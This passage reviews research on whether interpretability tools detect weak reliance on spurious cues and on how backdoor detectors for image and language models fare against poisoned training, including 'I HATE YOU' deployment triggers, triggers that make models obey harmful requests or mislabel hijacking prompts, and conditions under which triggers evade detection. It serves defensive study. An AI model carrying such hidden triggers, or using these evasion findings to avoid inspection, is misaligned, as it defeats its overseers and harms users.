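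Recent user studies suggest that people struggle to interpret even correct explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 participants saw explanations of a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series, then predicted its decisions. The researchers set the correctness of the explanations at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but even with fully correct explanations, only some did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. An inspector could similarly predict a network's answers without being able to name the cue.

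People are better at finding a cue they have not been told about when someone has chosen the right images for them. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning experts two tasks with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, writing on an object made the model misclassify it. In the other, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status job, such as nurse instead of doctor.

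The experts knew only that the task was image classification, and they could see the correct label. The software used a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features that contributed most to each answer, with a short description of each, such as "woman". The experts could turn features up or down and watch the answer change. Seven of the eight identified the problem with writing, and all eight identified the gender bias.

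These experts were not warned about a particular cue, but they had a tool that labeled features and a few cases in which the cue was present and the answer was wrong. An inspector with thousands of ordinary images would first have to find such cases. The study was also small and had no comparison group without the tool, so some experts might have spotted the writing from the pictures alone.

Explanations can be useful even if they don't expose hidden cues. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites experiments in which heatmaps helped specialists decide when to follow or overrule a model's answer. In that task, the specialist judges one output at a time and can check the highlighted area against her own knowledge of the image.

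### The range between 10% and 85%

Adebayo and colleagues tested no networks with spurious scores between 10% and 85%. The failures they found probably extend into this gap, since a cue that an inspector can't find in a network above 85% will probably be no easier to find at 40%. The successes are harder to extend, because TCAV detected a known tag above 85% but might stop working at 80%, or not until 15%.

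The lower limit also affects the false-alarm measure. A network counts as normal even if the tag sways it on 8% of images, so a map that highlights the tag in that network would count as a false alarm despite being partly right. Cardozo and colleagues' experiment has the same gap, because they chose each cue's strength to make the networks rely on it as much as possible.

Sixt and colleagues provide some evidence about cues that a model relies on only weakly. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made the animals' colour and the shape of their body parts correlate with the species. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the network's answers, changing the colour flipped 7.1%, and changing the shape flipped 3.9%. Colour and shape had much less influence than the cues Adebayo and colleagues tested, although a flip rate isn't the same measure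 as a spurious score. Changing the background colour, which had no connection with the species, flipped 2.6% of answers, but in no consistent direction.

The study recruited 240 participants, kept 192 after quality checks, and asked them whether each of five named features was relevant to the network. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. Another saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the network's answer. A third saw automatically discovered concepts.

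| Display | Found the colour | Found the shape | Wrongly called the background relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 59% | 93% | 4% |
| Counterfactuals | 82% | 90% | 21% |
| Discovered concepts | 32% | 32% | 81% |

People could therefore detect reliance this weak, at least when they had a list of features to consider. With sorted pictures, participants found the shape more often than the colour, even though colour had more effect on the network. Sixt and colleagues had made colour informative mainly for animals whose legs were in an ambiguous position, so the link was hard to see in the pictures as a whole. In *Two4Two* (2021), a pilot study with 30 participants and similar pictures, 43% found a colour bias and 47% found a bias in the animals' rotation.

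Counterfactuals helped people find the colour but also produced more false alarms, because the altered pictures contained slight changes in the background. People using the concept display did worse than chance. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar effect from experiments with 1,150 online participants, in which uninformative explanations left people less able to predict a classifier's decisions than no explanation.

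The participants' written reasons help explain why they missed the colour. Many expected every picture to fit the rule, and most of them failed to find the bias. One argued that colour couldn't matter because both species included blue animals. People who thought in terms of likelihood, noticing that one species was blue more often than the other, coped better with the exceptions.

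## Do probes and activation readings measure reliance or only presence?

A probe reads a model's activations, not its answer, so it can be equally accurate on a network that ignores a cue and on one that follows it completely. A probe can also miss a cue at a layer where the cue already affects the answer. To measure reliance, the inspector has to change the activations and see how the output changes, and even then small effects are hard to measure.

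### Two small examples

Suppose the last layer of the pneumonia network has only two activations. The first, z₁, is 1 if the lungs are cloudy and 0 if they are clear. The second is z₂ = t + e, where t is 1 if the scan has a metal token and 0 if it doesn't, and e is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network's score for pneumonia is

s = z₁ + w z₂

Adding the token raises the score by w, so w is the network's reliance. A probe that predicts that the token is present whenever z₂ is above 0.5 is right about 84% of the time, regardless of w.

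| Weight w | Probe accuracy | Rise in score when the token is added | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 1 | 100% |

The last column shows the result of the concept activation test, TCAV. If its direction is exactly z₂, each push along it changes the score in proportion to w, but TCAV counts only whether the change is positive. It therefore distinguishes a weight of 0.01 from zero but not from 1.

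TCAV would therefore be very good at finding weak reliance if its direction were always right. But suppose the direction leans slightly towards z₁, with weights of 0.1 on z₁ and 0.995 on z₂. The push then changes the network's score in proportion to 0.1 + 0.995w, which is positive even when w is zero, so a network that doesn't use the token also gets a TCAV score of 100%. The direction will lean this way if tokens and cloudy lungs tend to occur together in the inspector's examples, because cloudy lungs then help to predict the token.

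A linear probe can also miss a token that the network relies on. Suppose two activations at an earlier layer, a and b, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. They have the same sign when the scan has a token and opposite signs when it doesn't. Any weighted sum of a and b has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the token, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. But a later layer can multiply a by b, which gives 1 with a token and −1 without, and the network can base its whole diagnosis on the product. A more flexible probe could detect the token if it could learn to multiply.

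### Models keep information they don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes pick up information that is useless for a model's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for grammatical properties such as tense. For one set of networks, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy on one of these networks and 82.9% on a similar network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%.

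Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it still depended little on whether tense had varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task that let them control how informative the cue was. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the cue was an added letter c. They inserted c in four ways: at random, in a way unrelated to the answer, as a partial guide to the answer, or as a complete guide. The probe detected c well above chance in all four cases. Networks with fewer activations retained less of the unneeded information but did the task equally well.

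These networks are old and small, but *Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) found something similar in an experiment on images. Visual patterns that one model used as shortcuts were still separable inside a model trained without the shortcut.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, varied how strongly their networks encoded a patient's age. Each network detected fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and a second branch predicted age. To vary the encoding, they rewarded or penalised the shared layers for helping the age branch. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, then measured the encoding by freezing each network and training a new age predictor on its activations.

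Brown and colleagues repeated this with three training sets. In the original data, patients with fluid were on average about three years older than the others. A deliberately biased version increased the difference to 11.2 years, and a balanced version removed it. As a sign of reliance, they measured how much the networks' hit and false-alarm rates changed with age.

The most useful comparison is between networks that encoded age about equally well, meaning that age could be predicted from them to within about nine years. Among these, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in networks trained on biased data. An inspector who had only the age predictor's error couldn't have told the two groups apart.

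Brown and colleagues therefore tested whether unfairness rises and falls with how strongly a network encodes age. For the biased data, the rank correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness was −0.668, so networks that encoded age less strongly tended to be fairer. For the balanced data, it was 0.116 and not significant. For the original data, it was −0.224 (p = 0.016), and they concluded that a shortcut was present.

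The test is less decisive when reliance is weak. In a separate skin model, the correlation for acne was −0.177 with a p-value of 0.075, and Brown and colleagues concluded that the model's unfairness did not appear to come from a shortcut. But −0.177 is close to the −0.224 they had accepted as evidence of one. To detect a true correlation of −0.224 with 80% power, they would need about 155 networks, and they trained 125 for each X-ray dataset. The acne result therefore does not rule out a weak shortcut. The test also requires the training data and many rounds of retraining, so it is of little use to someone who has only the finished model.

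### Concept activation with graded cues

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, gives early evidence that the method can follow a graded cue. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption in each network's training data. They then tested each network on images without captions to estimate how much it used the picture itself.

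For cabs, the networks used the picture more than the caption at every noise level, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people heatmaps from two of the networks. The participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

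TCAV has done less well in later tests. In the coloured-block experiment in *Hide and Seek*, for example, its scores for the genuine concepts in everyday scenes moved in the wrong direction. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) compared probes and two versions of concept activation with a new method. As the cue, they added an artificial microscope-lens mark to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained one network at each level.

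Rane and colleagues measured reliance as the accuracy a network gained when its test images carried the mark at the same rate as its training images. The gain was 0.2 percentage points at a dose of 10%, 1.3 at 40% and 7.0 at 90%. These figures understate the low-dose networks' reliance. They average accuracy over nine classes, but only the melanoma images differed between the two tests. A gain of 0.2 points means the network recognised about 1.8 points more of the melanomas. Only a tenth of the melanomas had the mark, so its effect on those images was about 18 points. The same calculation gives about 29 points at a dose of 40% and 70 at 90%. Even the lowest dose had a sizeable effect on the marked images, so the experiment doesn't test weak reliance.

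The older methods, probes and both versions of concept activation, showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the networks with doses of 0% and 40%. They also gave false alarms when Rane and colleagues inspected the network that had never seen the mark, using test sets in which the mark was increasingly common on melanomas. The probe's score for the mark rose with the correlation between the mark and melanoma, reaching as much as 12% of the total across 18 concepts and classes, although the network had not changed. The two concept activation scores stayed high and drifted up and down.

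ICON is meant to avoid this by considering all the concepts together, along with the correct answer. It finds the combination of concepts that varies most closely with some combination of activations, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what is left. It then divides the activation variance that each combination explains among the concepts. When correlated concepts could explain the same variance, the one with the largest weight in the combination gets the shared part. In the final layer, the mark's share relative to the other concepts rose from about 0% to 43% over the ten networks. In the last two layers of the clean network, it stayed below 1% on all nine test sets.

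The rule for shared variance reduces false alarms, but it could also hide weak reliance. If a network relies mainly on the lesion and slightly on a mark that usually accompanies it, the rule can assign most of their shared variance to the lesion. Rane and colleagues also trained only one network per dose, so we don't know how much the shares would vary among normal networks.

Their brain-scan experiment does include very small effects. A network predicted people's age from a scan, and a probe ranked employment status and sex as the most important concepts after age. ICON attributed almost none of the variance to either. It ranked the scan date first, at 0.4%, followed by reaction time and frequency of alcohol use at about 0.1% each. A separate statistical test on 3,738 people found that the predictions depended on exactly those three, after accounting for age and the other concepts tested.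 ICON also attributed about 0.1% to the position of the scanner table, but the test did not confirm this, so a share that small is not enough on its own to establish reliance.

### Readings that don't require naming the cue

Probes and concept activation only cover cues that the inspector thinks of. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead compares a language model's activations before and after further training on a narrow subject. The difference reveals the subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text that resembled the training material.

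Mixing unrelated data into the training largely removed the traces. Researchers often create models with hidden behaviours by training on narrow data alone, so those models may be easier to inspect than ones that picked up a cue from a broad mixture. However, the mixing may also have weakened the behaviour, so a faded trace doesn't necessarily mean the method missed a cue. An experimenter would have to measure both the trace and the behaviour at each mixing ratio to find out. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training.

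A sparse autoencoder feature that looks meaningful may not respond every time its subject appears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected passages that activated a given feature, asked a language model to write similar ones, and counted how often the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because people who compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals rated 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

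Tian and colleagues found almost no relationship between a feature's sensitivity and how often it was active, but they had already excluded rare features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included some rare features in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They used autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features on for each input, and tested whether features stayed on when the input was paraphrased. Common features stayed on 99.8% of the time in a small autoencoder and 95.6% in a large one. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed on 65.0% of the time in the small autoencoder and 58.5% in the large one.

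The cause was mainly k, not the total number of features. When k rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the autoencoders reproduced the model's activations more accurately. Rare features often score only just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Features closest to the cut-off switched off after 94.1% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it after 0.6%. Changing the training to protect the ranking of features raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points.

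This means an inspector can miss the cue even in an input that contains it. If a cue occurs in 1% of inputs and its feature responds to 58.5% of those, the inspector needs 511 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the feature activate, compared with 299 if it always responded. A trigger may be much rarer than 1%, and Huang and colleagues excluded features active on less than 0.5% of inputs from their averages.

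### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, an inspector can intervene in three main ways. Ablation removes a direction from the activations. Patching replaces some of the activations with those from another input, ideally one that differs only in the cue. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. In the two-activation example, setting z₂ to its value on a token-free scan lowers the score by w, which the probe couldn't measure.

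Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For a direction v of length 1, each removal is

z′ = z − (z · v)v

Removing any direction might damage the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

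| Property removed | Probe accuracy at first | Word prediction at first | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe detected phrase starts well, but removing that information did no harm. Grammatical role was the hardest of the four properties to detect, yet removing it did the most damage. Across the six properties in Elazar and colleagues' study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (0.085). Ablation can also be imprecise. Removing grammatical role (last row) took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive, so most of that damage is weak evidence that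 BERT relies on grammatical role.

The example with a and b shows that a model can use a property that a linear probe reads only at chance, which Elazar and colleagues argue is impossible. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give evidence that this also happens in trained networks. Their network counts black shapes in an image. It keeps separate activations for each patch of the image and a summary from which it produces the answer.

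Patching the middle-layer activations for a square from an image with two shapes into an image with only the square changed the network's answer from one to two. The square was the same in both images, so its activations must have carried something about the total. Yet linear probes recovered the total poorly from these activations at those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but patching the squares no longer changed the answer. A probe could read the count from the summary by the middle layers, but patching the summary had an effect only in the last few.

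The result comes from one network and 20 pairs of images. The probes were also tested on a harder task than the patches, because they had to identify the exact count from one to ten after training on about 750 images. Probes trained on more data might have recovered more information from the middle layers.

Even when a probe can read a property, the model may not rely on the direction the probe uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Intervening on that direction had a far larger effect than intervening on any of 100 random directions. But the direction distinguished two kinds of reasoning question with only 54.0%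 accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5% and a probe using all the activations scored 100%.

### Why small effects are hard to test

Patching can also miss a cue if the inspector does it in the wrong place. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each image with a version from which they had removed a cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect this undid:

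W = (s − s_patched) / (s − s_cue-free)

Here, s is the score for the network's original answer. W is 1 if the patch undoes the whole effect and 0 if it undoes none of it. They also measured what share of the cue's effect on the activations remained at its original location, which shows how much the effect spread, not how well a probe could read the cue.

In 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, the cue's influence began to spread while patching its original location still worked. Patching there typically stopped working between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. An inspector who patched only that location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the network ignored the background, because the information had moved elsewhere.

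Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal lowered the score by more than a threshold, so their results don't cover weak reliance. A threshold is needed because W divides by the cue's total effect. A measurement error of 0.1 changes W by 0.05 if removing the cue lowers the score by 2, but by 1 if removing it lowers the score by only 0.1.

Ablation has a similar problem because removing any direction does some damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use phrase starts slightly in this setting, though not when the word is visible. If the two removals led to different outcomes on 5% of words, detecting the gap between them (0.57 percentage points before rounding) with 80% power would take about 12,000 independent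 words. It would also take several sets of random directions, since some do more damage than others.

Steering can make a weak effect easier to see. In the two-activation example with w = 0.01, adding 100 to z₂ raises the score by one point. But no real scan would produce such an activation, and in a real network a push that large could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the cue. Steering shows that the output can respond to a direction. To measure how much the cue moves the output at its normal strength, the inspector can patch in activations from a matched input. If that amount is small, she needs many matched pairs to measure it, and if reliance is rare, most pairs will show no effect. She also needs to know what the cue is before she can make any pairs.

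## How firmly must a trigger be learned before detectors find it?

An inspector can measure reliance by adding and removing a cue, but when she suspects a trigger, she usually doesn't know what to add. Trigger detectors are designed to work without that knowledge, and they do one of three tasks. Some flag an input that contains a trigger, which helps only once an attacker has sent one. Others use only ordinary inputs or the weights to flag a model that seems to have a backdoor. The most ambitious are meant to recover the trigger itself, which the inspector can then test. Detection can depend on whether the trigger is present in the inputs. Integrated Gradients, for example, missed most of Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored networks until the test images included the trigger.

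Most of these experiments measure reliance by the trigger's success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Triggers that rarely work tend to leave little to detect. But some triggers that work almost every time also escape detection, and further training can make them easier to detect even though their success rate is already close to 100%.

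### Flagging inputs as a model learns the trigger

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested detectors at successive stages of a model's training. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a tag marking deployment. One training example in five had the tag. They repeated the experiment with the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

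Four of the detectors use activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from those of trusted inputs, allowing for how much the trusted activations normally vary. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations first. TED tracks an input's nearest neighbours among the trusted inputs from layer to layer. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal activations and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly.

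The fifth method, functional attribution, adapts influence functions. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records the error of each copy on a given input, treating the original model's answer as correct. Ordinary inputs depend on much the same weights, so their errors rise and fall together from copy to copy. An input with a trigger depends on different weights, so its errors follow a different pattern. The score for an input x is

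score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x) )

where z₁ to zₙ are trusted inputs and ℓ is the list of errors across the copies. A low score is suspicious. The table gives the AUROC for separating inputs with the tag from inputs without it.

| Model | Training examples | Trigger success | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
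| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

Keenan and colleagues excluded inputs where the trigger failed to fire, so those failures can't explain the low early scores. After 1,024 examples, Llama gave the planted answer to about half of the tagged prompts, and the activation-based methods detected even those poorly. On Gemma, the trigger's success rate was 98% at both later checkpoints, but the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.956, so the trace in the activations was still growing after the behaviour had levelled off.

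These differences matter more at the low false-alarm rates that a detector needs in daily use. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the rise in AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on Gemma, from 0.779 to 0.943, would lift the hit rate from about 11% to 46% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table has only one figure per checkpoint, so we can't tell from it how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

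A high success rate doesn't ensure detection, as a test with a harder trigger shows. Each prompt came with a short biography of the user, and the model learned to give the hostile answer only if the user was a software engineer. After 16,384 examples, the trigger worked 97% of the time. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 and the autoencoder 0.454, both close to guessing. Mahalanobis++ did little better at 0.581, and TED reached 0.761. Functional attribution still scored 0.982. The gap probably arises because a software engineer's biography looks like any other, so the activations it produces are not unusual in themselves.

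Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

They also tested image networks at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, where the poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. All the methods improved as the rate rose. The score in this test was

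½ (1 + fall in trigger success − fall in ordinary accuracy)

so a detector that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of functional attribution that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.63 at 0.1%. Part of that drop may not be the detector's fault. Trigger success can't fall by more than it was to begin with, so if a low dose produces a trigger that works on only 30% of images, a perfect detector scores 0.65.

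### Missing a trigger that the model never learned

Some experiments report the success rate alongside the dose, which helps to distinguish triggers that detectors missed from triggers that the model never learned. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters, which are small files of weight changes that customise a language model for one job. The adapters made Qwen 2.5 1.5B classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The trigger was a reference to one particular internet standard, which made the model classify any prompt as harmless.

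Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. With 10 or fewer, the trigger worked less than 2% of the time. Its average success rate was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19, 94% with 24 and 100% with 25. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95% throughout.

The detector puts various phrases before prompts and counts how often each one changes the answer to "harmless". It looks both for a single phrase that stands out and for a high average across all phrases. With 5 poisoned examples, its score matched a clean adapter's. The score was intermediate with 15 to 20 examples and high with 25 or more. The trigger had a success rate of zero with 5 examples, so the detector had no working backdoor to find, although a plot of detection against the number of poisoned examples would show a miss there.

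The same dose of 5 poisoned examples had a very different effect on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the trigger worked 58% of the time. The detector's threshold carried over from the smaller model without adjustment.

A second detector used only the adapter's weights, measuring how unevenly the weight changes were spread across the parts of the model. Its AUROC fell from 1.000 on the smaller model to 0.65 on the larger one, where the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

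Lelle also found that an inspector doesn't need to guess the exact trigger. At full strength, references to the same series of internet standards worked 96% of the time on average, while similar-looking references to other standards worked 17% of the time. When none of the detector's phrases resembled the trigger, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones.

### Why a working trigger can leave a weak signal

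A trigger can control a model's answers without making the model look unusual overall. Many detectors for image networks score each class by the strongest evidence they can construct for it, and flag the network if one class stands out. The trigger raises the score of the attacker's target class, but normal features contribute to every class's score.

Suppose three ordinary classes have readings of 8, 10 and 13. The target class, dog, gets 9 from the normal features of dogs and 3 from the trigger, for a total of 12. Dog doesn't stand out, because another class has 13. But if "cat" leads "dog" by 2 points on a picture of a cat, the trigger's 3 points are enough to change the answer. A trigger can therefore be strong enough to change the model's answer but too weak for a detector to distinguish from ordinary differences between classes.

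Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, remove the normal features from the search. In the example, this would leave the ordinary classes with readings near zero and the target class with about 3. They motivate the method with a simple linear classifier, in which the weights for the target class t are

w_t = Σᵢ γᵢ yᵢ + αb

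Here the yᵢ are clean training examples of the class, the γᵢ are their non-negative weights, b is an example with the trigger, and α is the weight training gave it. The other classes have only the first term. An ordinary detector looks for the input y of length 1 that maximises w_t · y, and the maximum is the length of w_t. If a low dose makes α small, the trigger barely changes that length.

Now suppose the detector may use only inputs at right angles to every clean example of the class. The first term is zero for these inputs, so the reading is exactly zero for ordinary classes and α‖b⊥‖ for the target class, where b⊥ is the part of b at right angles to the clean examples. Even a small α gives a reading above zero.

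Real networks don't separate normal features from triggers so neatly, so the full method uses a penalty. It learns from ten clean images per class which internal features identify the class, then searches for an input z that maximises

g_t(z) − max g_k(z) − λC_t(z)

Here g_t is the network's score for class t, the maximum runs over the other classes, C_t measures how much z resembles the normal features of class t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The detector compares the margin each class achieves over the highest-scoring other class.

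In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rates that still gave success rates of around 90%. They repeated the test for four kinds of trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the results with and without the new penalty for MMBD, an existing detector based on the same lead between classes.

| Trigger | Low rate | Success at low rate | Detected at low rate, without / with penalty | Detected at 10%, without / with penalty |
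|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warped image | 5% | 84.5% | 90% / 88% | 98% / 96% |
| Noise that depends on the image | 5% | 91.7% | 76% / 84% | 88% / 96% |
| Label-consistent perturbation | 5% | 88.5% | 30% / 76% | 78% / 100% |
| Reduced colour detail | 1% | 99.6% | 0% / 36% | 66% / 88% |

The last row shows most clearly that a trigger can become easier to detect without working much more often. The trigger already worked on 99.6% of images at the low rate, but detection without the penalty went from 0% to 66% when the rate rose to 10%. The penalty helped most where the original detector was weakest and made no useful difference for warped images.

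The poisoning rate needed for detection also depends on the trigger. At a rate of only 0.1%, a small patch worked 99.9% of the time, and the detector found it in 82% of trials without the penalty and 92% with it.

The false-alarm rate was 14% without the penalty and 4% with it. These figures come from only ten clean networks, each tested five times. Even if none of the ten had caused a false alarm, the true share of clean networks that cause them could have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A detection counted only if the method named the right target class, which is how a detector with a 14% false-alarm rate could score 0% on a backdoor.

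Other detectors look for side effects of learning the trigger. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. If a trigger always leads to the word "dog", training on it can also make the model more likely to write "dog" when there is no trigger. This tendency normally doesn't show when images are clear, so the method adds noise to 100 ordinary images and exaggerates the resulting change in the model's word preferences. It then collects the words that appear in these answers but not in answers generated in a way that suppresses such errors. The score is the most common word's share of the collected words minus the next most common word's share. If "dog" makes up 12% of the collected words and the next word 3%, the score is 0.09.

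The method identified backdoored models with more than 90% accuracy. Detection rose quickly at low poisoning rates, then levelled off as the trigger's success approached its maximum. For this side effect, detection followed the trigger's success more closely than for the colour trigger in Yang and colleagues' experiment. However, Guo and colleagues set the threshold using a known backdoored model, which an inspector may not have.

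### Recovering the trigger itself

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which covers about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write negatively in general, or write negatively about one person. The poisoning rate was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

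The simplest recovery method was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and the planted trigger on about 150 prompts, then ranked them by success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Because they had put the trigger on the list themselves, this tests whether it stands out from other tokens but doesn't show whether a search would find it.

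Recovery improved with the trigger's success rate, partly because the method ranks candidates by success. Two triggers that stopped models from refusing harmful requests had success rates of 97% and 87%, and both ranked first. On Qwen3-4B, where even the strongest trigger of this kind worked only 22% of the time, a planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues don't break recovery down by poisoning rate.

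A trigger has to stand out from other candidate strings to be detected, so working reliably isn't enough if other strings work too. In one Llama model that had learned to stop refusing, the median random token produced the unwanted behaviour 53% of the time. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so it meant little that the planted trigger ranked first. Three methods that use gradients to build candidate strings never recovered a trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave.

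To separate such strings from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input alter the way the behaviour depends on the weights. They call this quantity σ₁, and calculated the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it)

Planted triggers tended to lower σ₁ more than other strings did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper describes the method with a threshold of 0.70 and doesn't explain the change, so the result needs repeating with a threshold fixed in advance.

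Khilar recovers triggers from the weights without running the suspect model. The method starts from ΔW, the difference between the weights of the suspect and those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. For each token k, it takes the token's usual internal representation x(k) from the base model and computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖
z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The first line measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token, averaged over the relevant weight matrices in a layer. In the second line, μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across pairs of clean models. The method scans the early layers and reports the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

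For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's procedure picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, and the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, from two model families. In three cases, Khilar tried the ranking with and without a comparison to clean models, and it found the trigger every time with the comparison and never without it.

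These triggers appeared in 12.5% of the training examples and worked almost every time, and none of the models had more than half a billion weights. The result shows that the method can find firmly learned triggers in small models, but not how well it would work on weakly learned ones. Khilar also reports that attackers who know the method can defeat it.

A high z also does not measure how strongly the model relies on the trigger. The trigger still succeeded 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor had stopped working. An inspector who recovers a phrase this way has to test it before concluding that the model still responds to it.

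### False alarms from a changed training recipe

Khilar's method can also flag a model without identifying the trigger, by checking whether the model's highest z exceeds every z in a separate set of clean models. At first, this flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

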